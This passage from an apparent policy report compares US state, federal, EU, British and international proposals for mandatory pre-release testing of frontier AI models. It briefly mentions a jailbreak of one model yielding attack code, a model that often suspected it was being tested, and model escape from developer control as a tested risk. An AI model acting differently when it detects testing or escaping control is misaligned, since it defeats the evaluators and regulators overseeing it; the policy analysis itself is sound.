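New York's legislature had also voted to prohibit releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a text much closer to California's before signing it in December 2025. Among the remaining differences, New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and lets a state office write further rules. Bullock thinks New York could use those rules to demand more from developers, but he doubts that a state financial regulator could oversee California software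 companies as closely as a federal department could.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire independent auditors. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the law sets few requirements for the audit beyond following generally accepted standards. Bullock expects auditors to compete by offering easy audits, as he fears they would under Anthropic's draft bill.

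### Europe's duty to test

The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, including by red teaming. A developer that published a policy but skipped the tests would still break the law. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of California's computing threshold. It also covers dangers that the American laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation.

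The act doesn't explain how to run a good evaluation. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the act, or show it another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

A developer that follows the Code has to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the developer looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. It also has to give evaluators adequate access and time. A regulator has to judge whether the evaluators could do their work competently, rather than whether the developer kept the model off the market for a set number of days. This is similar to Anthropic's proposal to treat too little time or access as a violation, and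 it leaves the same room for disagreement about how much time or access is enough.

The European Commission's AI Office doesn't approve models before release. A developer normally sends it a report by the day of release, so the office may not learn that a testing window was too short until customers have the model. The office can then ask for documents, test the model itself, and in serious cases have the developer restrict or withdraw it.

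The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, a year after they began. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The largest fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or about 11 days of sales, which is a much more serious threat than a fine worth eight minutes of sales.

A fine may still come slowly. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it two years later. At the pace of autumn 2026, Anthropic would replace its leading model about ten times in two years. A late fine could still make a developer more careful with its next model, but it wouldn't protect anyone from the model that led to the fine.

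### How the Great American AI Act became FRONTIER

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to back a federal AI law that would override state laws. Trahan agreed to work with him after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its hacking capabilities, Bullock reports. On June 4, 2026, they released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which was 269 pages long, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

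Much of the part on frontier models copied the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds close matches in the duties to publish a framework, report on new models and disclose incidents. The main addition was a system of independent verification organizations, private companies that the government would have licensed to check developers' precautions. Every large developer would have had to hire one and undergo an assessment every six months. CAISI could have ordered extra assessments after an incident or a major change to a model.

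It was unclear what would happen if a verifier found the precautions inadequate. Bullock points out that CAISI could penalize a developer for not hiring a verifier or for withholding records, but perhaps not for ignoring the verifier's advice. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes a stronger check, in which a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a dangerous product. The attorney general would still have to win the case before the release date.

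The FRONTIER Act followed seven weeks later, without the draft's sections on subjects such as schools and jobs. It limited the verification duty to "very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It also gave the commerce secretary a new power to stop a model, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out in several steps:

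1. The secretary makes a preliminary decision that developing, releasing or internally using a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.
2. The developer gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
3. The secretary can then suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order.
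4. A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.

This power would have been much clearer than the export-control letter Anthropic received in June. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes it as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The Fable 5 jailbreak might not have qualified, because for weapons the bill counts only help that isn't publicly available, and Anthropic had found that older models could write the same attack code.

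A fine of $10 million a day for defying an order would be less than 6% of what Anthropic was earning each day in August. Willful violations would also be crimes, which would probably worry executives more.

The emergency power does little about short testing, because the secretary needs evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and a developer that tests for three days may not have found the danger yet. Testers' uncertainty about whether a model is safe is a good reason to keep testing but would be a weak basis for an emergency order. An order also couldn't recall an open-weight model.

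The verifiers could have helped more. They would have had access to the largest developers' staff, records and systems, and their work would have covered internal use, so they might have learned about a model months before its launch. But they would mainly have assessed whether a company's precautions as a whole were good enough, and they would have had to report only every six months. The July text did not require them to finish examining a new model before customers got it.

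The bill also set a standard that would be difficult to apply. Precautions were acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a verifier would have to compare, for example, faster medical research with a small and very uncertain chance of a pandemic. A developer that wanted to release early could claim large benefits that nobody could check in time.

Supporters hope competition will make verifiers better. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that no developer would hire a verifier known to be slow or incompetent, and that the Commerce Department could take away the license of one that did poor work. The threat of losing a license is useful, but competition could also drive business away from a verifier that insists on another month of tests.

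### The bills of December 2026

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to organize evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
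| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What can stop a release | A government order against a dangerous model | No release without approval | Failure to meet federal safety standards, or an order from the commerce secretary |
| Status | Revised bill | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft released December 2 |

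Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so it leaves developers the most freedom. Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, and Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect turn the Trump administration's informal practice into law. In September, Schiff had called for independent monitors inside AI companies and a law requiring every developer to accept them (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

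The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal deployment as well as before release to customers. The bill also includes the liability rule mentioned earlier.

The draft goes beyond testing rules and would let CAISI limit development itself. CAISI could restrict how fast a developer's capabilities grow or how much the developer puts into building new models. It could also require a certain amount of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

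Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress had passed the draft on the day of its release, most of its measures would begin in June 2028. Anthropic could release about eight more generations of models in those 18 months.

Some of this delay is hard to avoid. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the main requirements of OpenAI's blueprint depend on evaluation methods that don't exist yet, and the government also has to hire people who can use them. But a minimum testing window doesn't require new science, and developers already know how to give outsiders access to a model. Congress could start with those two requirements within weeks and add the harder standards later.

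None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The original FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee when LegiScan recorded its status. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally joined her revised bill.

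Senate leaders have been negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report on talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. It would also let the government block certain unsafe models, though developers could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

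### Whether federal law should override the states

Congress can pass a law that prevents states from enforcing their own rules on the same subject, which is called preemption. Many Republicans and technology companies wanted a federal AI law mainly because it could preempt state laws, leaving developers with one set of rules to follow instead of up to 50.

The first attempt, a provision in a 2025 budget bill, would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years and offered almost nothing in return. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December of that year, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" laws, as CSIS describes.

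The draft Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, in exchange for federal rules on transparency and audits. It defined development to include evaluating a model and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. A state therefore probably could not have required 60 days of testing during those years, even though the draft itself set no minimum.

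Bullock thought the draft's federal rules were the best anyone had proposed, but that it preempted state laws so broadly that it was worse than nothing. No earlier law had used the wording of its preemption clause, so nobody could be sure which state laws it would override. He would have accepted narrower preemption, with each federal rule replacing only the state rules on the same subject. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

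The July version of FRONTIER came close to the exchange Bullock wanted. It would have stopped states from adding duties on outside audits, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risks. Those subjects don't include a waiting period before release, though a court might have treated required outside testing as an audit. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

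The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on standards for AI audits, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The very large developers would have had up to a year to hire a verifier after the government licensed the first one with room for new clients. If Illinois had to stop requiring audits before then, some developers could have gone for a time without any mandatory audit.

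By December, all three leading bills had dropped the idea of overriding stronger state laws. In her office's announcement, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling." But as recently as September, the Senate negotiators' bill would have overridden state laws. A bill probably needs votes from both parties to pass the Senate, and an override could easily return in exchange for those votes.

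There are good reasons for the main testing rules to be federal, since the federal government has access to classified information about weapons and can build a larger staff of experts than any state. But states have acted first, and Congress has taken much of its legislative text from their laws. A federal minimum that left states free to require longer testing would let them continue to act first. Developers would find this more complicated than a single national standard, but perhaps not by much, since the laws in California, New York and Illinois are already similar and a developer can meet the strictest of them everywhere.

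### Developers, safety groups and opponents

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed and has since called for a federal law, but its own draft bill was much less popular with safety advocates than FRONTIER. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The bill would also override some state laws.

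Hashim argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The draft and FRONTIER use the same thresholds for deaths and damage, so the thresholds can't be the whole explanation. The bigger differences are in procedure, including the draft's requirement that a court weigh the harm of blocking a model. Anthropic defended the draft as sensible policies that it had promoted openly since June. Days later it said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

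Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has asked Congress to require a fixed number of days of testing before release. OpenAI's blueprint leaves release decisions to developers. A developer may welcome a rule that also binds its rivals but still prefer one that lets it keep its launch date.

Safety groups mostly praised the July version of FRONTIER while asking for more. In *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced," though he still saw flaws. Nathan Calvin of Encode considered it meaningfully better than the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation also considered it an improvement but wanted critical changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

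Industry opponents have objected to the cost of complying with many state laws and to rules that might slow American companies. Some have spent heavily to promote this view. Leading the Future, a political group funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The law firm ArentFox Schiff reported that many observers expected the June draft to fail, partly because of industry opposition.

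FRONTIER's sponsors tried to answer these objections by limiting its heaviest duties to the richest companies. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin said the bill left out "the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem." This answers the objections well for small companies but less well for the large developers, whose launches a strict testing rule would delay.

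### What would have changed for GPT-6 Astra

The release of GPT-6 Astra is a useful case for comparing the laws and bills. Apollo Research had only three days to test the model. It found no clear danger but didn't have enough evidence to rule one out.

SB 53 was already in force, but it does not require more than three days of testing. OpenAI published its system card with the release, as the law allows. The RAISE Act would have made no obvious difference either, unless New York had used its power to write stricter rules.

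The EU's Code gives a regulator more grounds to challenge a developer's testing. The AI Office could ask whether three days was adequate, and Apollo's conclusion would be good evidence that it wasn't. OpenAI could reply that it had other testers and had run many automated tests. Even if the office disagreed, customers could keep using Astra during the dispute.

Under the July version of FRONTIER, a verifier could have examined OpenAI's precautions for months and warned the company that its testing was too rushed. OpenAI could still have released Astra on the same day. The commerce secretary would have had little basis for an emergency order, since Apollo had reported uncertainty rather than an imminent catastrophe.

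The MONITOR Act would have kept Astra off the market until OpenAI had approval. How much longer the tests lasted would have depended on what evidence the reviewers demanded. If they accepted a three-day test, the launch might not have been delayed. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would have started before OpenAI's staff began using the model, so they would probably have had much longer than three days, with the launch delayed by less than the added testing time.

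A simple minimum testing time would have had a more predictable effect. If the law had guaranteed outside evaluators 20 business days with a nearly final version, Apollo would have had about four weeks. OpenAI could have avoided most of the delay by giving Apollo access earlier, as long as it didn't change the model much afterward. Apollo might still have struggled to interpret a model that so often suspected it was in a test, but it would have had time to try more than one way around the problem.

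## How far one country's testing rule can reach

If Britain alone had required 60 days of testing for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could have launched it everywhere else on September 3 and in Britain two months later. How much a testing rule achieves depends on what the government can do to a developer that ignores it. The government may be able to act against the company's people and property within its borders, keep the company's products out of its market, or cut off the chips and computing power the company needs.

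### Territory, markets and chips

A government has the most power over developers on its own territory. It can inspect their offices, prosecute their executives and forbid them to release a model anywhere in the world. When the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to deny foreigners access to Fable 5, the company shut the model down for every user. Only a government with this kind of power can easily regulate internal deployment, because a company that uses a model in-house isn't selling it to anyone.

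A government with power only over its own market can bar a developer from selling there. The developer can then follow the rule everywhere, launch late in that market or stay out of it. Rules about what to test tend to spread to other countries, since a developer that has fixed a fault for European customers has little reason to leave it in the American version. A waiting period doesn't spread in the same way, because a developer can block users in one region at almost no cost and launch on time everywhere else.

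Control over chips matters because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced ones. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, relying on machines from the Dutch company ASML. US export rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology. But a government can't use this control to demand a particular test at short notice, because a developer can keep using the chips it already has.

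| | Developers on its territory | Market | Chips and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI | The world's largest economy | Controls exports of most advanced AI chips |
| European Union | Mistral, which trails the frontier | About 450 million people and a sixth of the world economy | The Dutch government can restrict exports of ASML's machines |
| Britain | Google DeepMind, which has an American parent company | About 70 million people and 3% of the world economy | Very little |
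| China | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot | 1.4 billion people, but the leading American chatbots aren't on sale there | Makes less advanced chips and refines most of the world's rare earths |

Of the four, only the United States is strong in all three columns, and each strength supports the others. An American developer that disliked a testing law would find it hard to move abroad, because the government could refuse to license chips for the developer's new data centers.

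Since August 2023, China has required public chatbots that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment before launching on the mainland. The assessment mostly covers political and illegal content, but it shows that a government can require checks before release without ending its AI industry.

### The British argument over a testing law

On December 5, 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, asked AI developers to let independent testers examine their models before release. *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) reports that she addressed companies "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai." She wanted such testing to become an established requirement, as it is for aircraft and medicines, and to cover open-weight models (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). "Released models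 cannot be recalled," she said (Constantin, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, 2026). Metreweli also compared AISI's £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, of which it is about 0.004%.

The next day, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test. He told the BBC that no single country could pass such a law and that Britain might legislate and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law. The government would rather seek international agreement through its planned Manchester Compact.

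In mid-2025, the minister Feryal Clark was asked whether the UK government would make testing before deployment mandatory. She replied that it would bring forward AI legislation, but did not say whether this would require such testing (Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*). *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill* (Hersey (2025)) reports that by December 2025 the technology minister no longer expected a general AI bill in the next session of Parliament.

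Members of Parliament kept pressing for stronger AI regulation. In May 2026 Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's analysis before release had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualized images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach (Westminster Brief). In September Alex Sobel proposed a ban on developing superintelligent AI. The government refused to back it but left room for narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A committee that Sobel chairs also called for a new oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

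The most detailed case came in November from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI policy, including that officials have no legal right to examine a model, that developers don't have to produce safety evidence before release, and that nobody has the power to block a release. The committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction, but Byrne argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

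Byrne is right about the law, but Reynolds is concerned with how developers would respond. Suppose Britain accounts for 3% of Anthropic's revenue, in line with its share of the world economy. At the August 2026 rate of $65 billion a year, that is about $2 billion a year. Suppose also that Britain makes Anthropic wait 30 days before each of five releases a year, and that Anthropic loses a tenth of its British sales during each wait because customers have to use the older model. It would lose about $80 million a year in sales. Even if the tests cost another $80 million a year, leaving Britain would cost Anthropic far more than staying, unless its profit margin there was very thin, so it would probably stay and launch late.

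AISI could lose its early access more easily, because developers give it voluntarily and would lose no customers by ending it. Officials fear that a new regulator could cause that loss, according to a *Guardian* report that Constantin summarizes. They have reason to value the access, since AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours. But Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI when Britain had no testing law, so keeping testing voluntary doesn't guarantee access.

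The US government could also cut Britain off. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. This is probably the best reason for Reynolds to worry, although it would be awkward for the White House to punish Britain for requiring a 30-day test when it asks American developers for something similar. The White House also doesn't need a British law as a reason to cut Britain off. The June order over Fable 5 applied to British users and all other foreigners.

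A British waiting period could also backfire by letting criminals abroad use a new model to attack British hospitals while the hospitals' security staff waited for it. Britain could avoid this by exempting developers from the wait if they gave AISI a nearly final model at least 30 days before its first release anywhere. AISI could run its tests at the same time as CAISI, so a developer that already allowed 30 days for American testers would lose no time. METR's long testing window for Mythos 5.2 suggests that this can be practical for a major model.

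The government may also want more power than Reynolds's remarks suggest. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October. The addition would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Officials could use this power to demand a test when they were worried about a model, without requiring one before every release. A foreign developer could still refuse, and Britain would have to decide whether to shut that developer out of its market.

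### What Europeans have had to wait for

Companies have often launched AI products later in the European Union than elsewhere, so its record is useful for judging whether Reynolds's fear is justified. The table lists some of the best-known cases since 2023.

| Product | Available elsewhere | Available in the EU | Delay | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Already available | Offline from March 31 to April 28, 2023 | Four weeks | An order from Italy's data protection authority |
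| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Nearly four months | Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | Ten months | Not clearly explained |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Data protection |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Excluded by the license | No end date | Unpredictable regulation |
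| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Five months | Competition rules |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | 12 weeks | Not clearly explained |
| OpenAI's deep research tool | February 2, 2025 | February 5, 2025 | Three days | Not clearly explained |

These delays show that regulation can keep Europeans waiting months for access. Britain got Bard and Claude at the same time as the United States, so being outside EU law seems to have helped. It didn't help with Sora, which reached Britain on the same day as the EU.

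The record provides much less evidence about a duty to test for catastrophic risks. The companies that gave reasons for delaying releases in Europe mostly cited data protection or competition law, and the AI Act's duties for the most capable models began only in August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and elsewhere five days after those duties began. The earlier delays also affected consumer products more than the underlying models. OpenAI, for example, made GPT-4 and GPT-4o available in Europe at launch.

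The reasons companies give aren't neutral evidence either. Meta told Axios in 2024 that it was withholding its vision models because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment," while it was publicly arguing against European rules. It also gave those models away, so it lost no direct sales by excluding Europeans. The hosted products in the table, which companies could earn money from, all arrived eventually.

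So if Britain passes a vague or demanding law, it should expect developers to launch models there late, but probably not to withhold the leading ones permanently. This could change, because the European Commission has only been able to fine developers under the AI Act since August 2026, and a large fine might make them more cautious about launching in Europe.

### Whether waiting would hand the lead to China

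American opponents of regulation worry instead that Chinese developers might catch up if the United States delays its own, and that the most capable models would then come from companies American law doesn't cover. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety."

How much this matters depends on the size of the American lead. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The best Chinese open-weight models were still some months behind in December 2026. These estimates compare released models, so they leave out stronger ones that American developers use internally.

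If American developers had to wait 60 days before each release, a seven-month lead over Chinese models in public releases would shrink from about 210 days to 150 and stay there, because every release would be delayed equally. A 30-day wait would leave a lead of 180 days. But if the lead is only four months, a 60-day wait would halve it, and a 10-month review like the one for most new drugs would put Chinese models ahead on either estimate. Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against slow licensing but a fairly weak one against a few weeks of testing.

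The real loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers train their own models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that an unnamed US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. If American developers released a model 60 days later, Chinese developers would have to start copying it 60 days later. If that delayed their own next model by 20 days, the American lead would shrink by 40 days instead of 60.

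A wait before release would also do little to slow American research, since developers could keep using their new models internally. The US government could use the models for defense in the meantime. The concern about slowing research is stronger for rules that cover training and internal deployment, which a good testing regime may also need. If those checks held up research for 60 days with every generation of models, the delays would add up.

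### When the rival model is a free download

A release rule also couldn't stop a criminal from downloading a model whose weights were published abroad, even if waiting times were shorter. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two weeks after launching it. A government outside China could still forbid local cloud companies to offer such a model before someone had tested it, which would keep many businesses from using it.

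Suppose an American model gains a dangerous hacking skill, and Chinese open-weight models match it seven months later. An American testing rule can't stop criminals from getting the skill from the Chinese models, but it can make them less likely to get it seven months earlier by getting past the American model's badly tested safeguards. It can also give hospitals and software companies advance notice of attacks that will soon be cheap, so that they have time to repair their systems. They need that notice because Kimi K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking than its predecessor, even after Moonshot deliberately weakened that skill.

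Governments can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with several DeepSeek models in 2025. But they usually have to wait until the weights are public, and by then they can only tell people how to protect themselves.

### Using chip controls to buy time

The United States can try to lengthen its lead by limiting Chinese developers' access to computing power. These developers had been renting Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, which let them avoid controls on importing them. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

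Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If its rate of progress also halved, it would fall another six months behind in a year, three times the delay that a 60-day wait would cause for the Americans.

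The actual effect will probably be smaller. The US government can grant licenses, and Chinese developers can use domestic chips or find ways around the rule. Each new model may also be a bigger step, so releasing half as often doesn't necessarily mean improving half as fast. A company that dislikes the rule has some reason to exaggerate the harm, though it might equally want to understate it to reassure investors. The rule is also too new to have had much effect on the models available in December.

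Even if American developers' lead over Chinese ones grows, they may not use the extra time for testing. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and both companies were months ahead of the Chinese developer Moonshot, so each had more reason to worry about the other than about Chinese competitors. Slowing Chinese developers makes it safer for the United States to require longer tests, but it doesn't give either company a reason to run them voluntarily.

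## Obstacles to a testing rule shared between countries

If the United States and China both made developers wait 60 days before each release, the gap between American and Chinese models would stay the same. Governments could then require more testing without worrying about falling behind. If each country sets its own rule, a government that cuts the wait from 60 days to 30 gives its developers a 30-day advantage over those still waiting 60. Other governments then have a reason to cut their waits too, and they may all end up with no wait and no advantage, like the two labs that cut testing short. Under a shared rule, a country that relaxed its law would gain an advantage only until the others noticed and responded.

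### What the rule would contain

Governments would have to agree on which models to cover. Computing power is the easiest measure, but the EU and California already disagree on the threshold, with the EU's set at a tenth of California's. A developer could stay below either threshold by distilling a stronger model, so the rule should also cover any model that does as well as a covered one on agreed tests. The rule would also have to include open-weight models, or developers could avoid it by giving their models away.

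The rule would also need to set a minimum list of tests and a minimum testing time, though any country could require more. For example, testers might get a nearly final version for 30 days and check whether it can help with biological weapons, break into computer networks or escape its developer's control. That would be ten times as long as Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra.

The obvious tester is a government institute in the developer's own country, but foreign governments might suspect it of going easy on a local company. A second institute, from another member country, could test the model at the same time. The members would also have to decide what happens if a model does badly. A shared power to block releases would be very hard to agree on, because each government would be giving other governments a say over its companies. The members could at first leave the decision to the developer's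 home country, but that country could then allow the release of a model that had done badly.

Members could punish a breach by keeping the model out of their markets and forbidding their cloud companies to host it. Suppose, as in the British example, that a developer loses a tenth of its sales during each wait. With five 60-day waits a year, it would lose about 8% of its annual sales by obeying the rule. If a ban in the other member countries would cost it 40%, breaking the rule pays only when the chance of a ban is below about one in five. The threat is weaker against a developer that gives its models away, or one whose home country is powerful enough that other members would hesitate to impose a ban.

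### Governments that want to lead

A lead in AI can be worth more to a government than to a company, because the government can also use the models for defense and spying. President Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in the AI race (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

A shared wait before release would not take that lead away, but the leading country would have the most to lose if a rival secretly broke the rule. Governments could reduce this worry by making the rule binding only once every country with a frontier developer had joined, so that no country had to go first. The list of required countries should be short. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named countries and is still not in force 30 years later.

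At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, meet by November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. According to Berkowitz, it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes China's one-page statement as light on details. It also quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make the countries' stable relations more durable.

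Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the new American licensing rule for chips took effect. Xi said the two countries should coordinate on AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026). Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after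 the talks.

None of this would require a company to test a model. At the same summit Trump vowed to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting*, though he added that "we have to be careful." A treaty that let foreign institutes test American models would probably fit his description.

The talks may still be useful preparation. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen expects progress to be much easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls. He thinks results on easy subjects can build trust for harder ones.

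### What an inspector would need to see

Governments are unlikely to keep to a shared rule unless they can tell whether the others are keeping to it. The release date is public. To confirm that testers had the model for 30 days before that, an inspector would need:

- **A fingerprint of the model.** On the first day of testing, the developer would compute a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file of parameters, and give it to the inspector. If even one parameter has changed by the release date, the new hash won't match.
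- **A record of the safeguards.** This would include the filters and standing instructions around the model.
- **The testers' own logs.** They would show when the testers used the model, what they asked, how it answered and whether the developer limited their access.
- **Customer records.** The inspector would check that the developer hadn't already given the model to a large number of "preview" users.

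Requiring an exact match would be too strict, because developers should repair the faults that testers find. The rule would have to allow small, documented changes. With a hosted model, the inspector would also have to check that customers get the registered version. One way is to send the same questions to the public service and to a reference copy, then compare the answers.

Inspectors could check the logs without repeating all the work. Suppose a developer and a friendly institute faked 5% of the sessions in their logs. An inspector who picks 60 sessions at random and reruns them on the registered model has a 95% chance of picking at least one fake, whether the logs contain 20,000 sessions or 240,000. Models often answer the same question differently, so the logs would have to include the settings needed to reproduce an answer, and some honest sessions might still fail to match. Genuine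 logs also don't prove that the tests were any good.

Finding an undeclared model is much harder. If one chip performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, a training run of $10^{26}$ operations takes 10,000 chips about 116 days. A data center of that size uses roughly as much electricity as 15,000 American homes, so foreign intelligence services have a fair chance of noticing it. But they can't tell from outside what the chips are computing. After training, a small team could use the model on perhaps a few dozen chips.

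The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded a weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people.

A shared rule could start with public releases, which a country can't hide, and require member countries to declare their largest data centers and training runs. Legal protection for employees who report a secret model would also help. Developers' internal use of models would remain so hard to verify that each government should probably rely on its own inspectors for that, at least at first.

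### Secret capabilities and the British testers

If a tester finds that a model can break into a certain kind of network, that finding would be useful to spies. A rival government can learn how strong another country's models are even from a score. In September 2026, concerns about revealing such information disrupted testing between two close allies.

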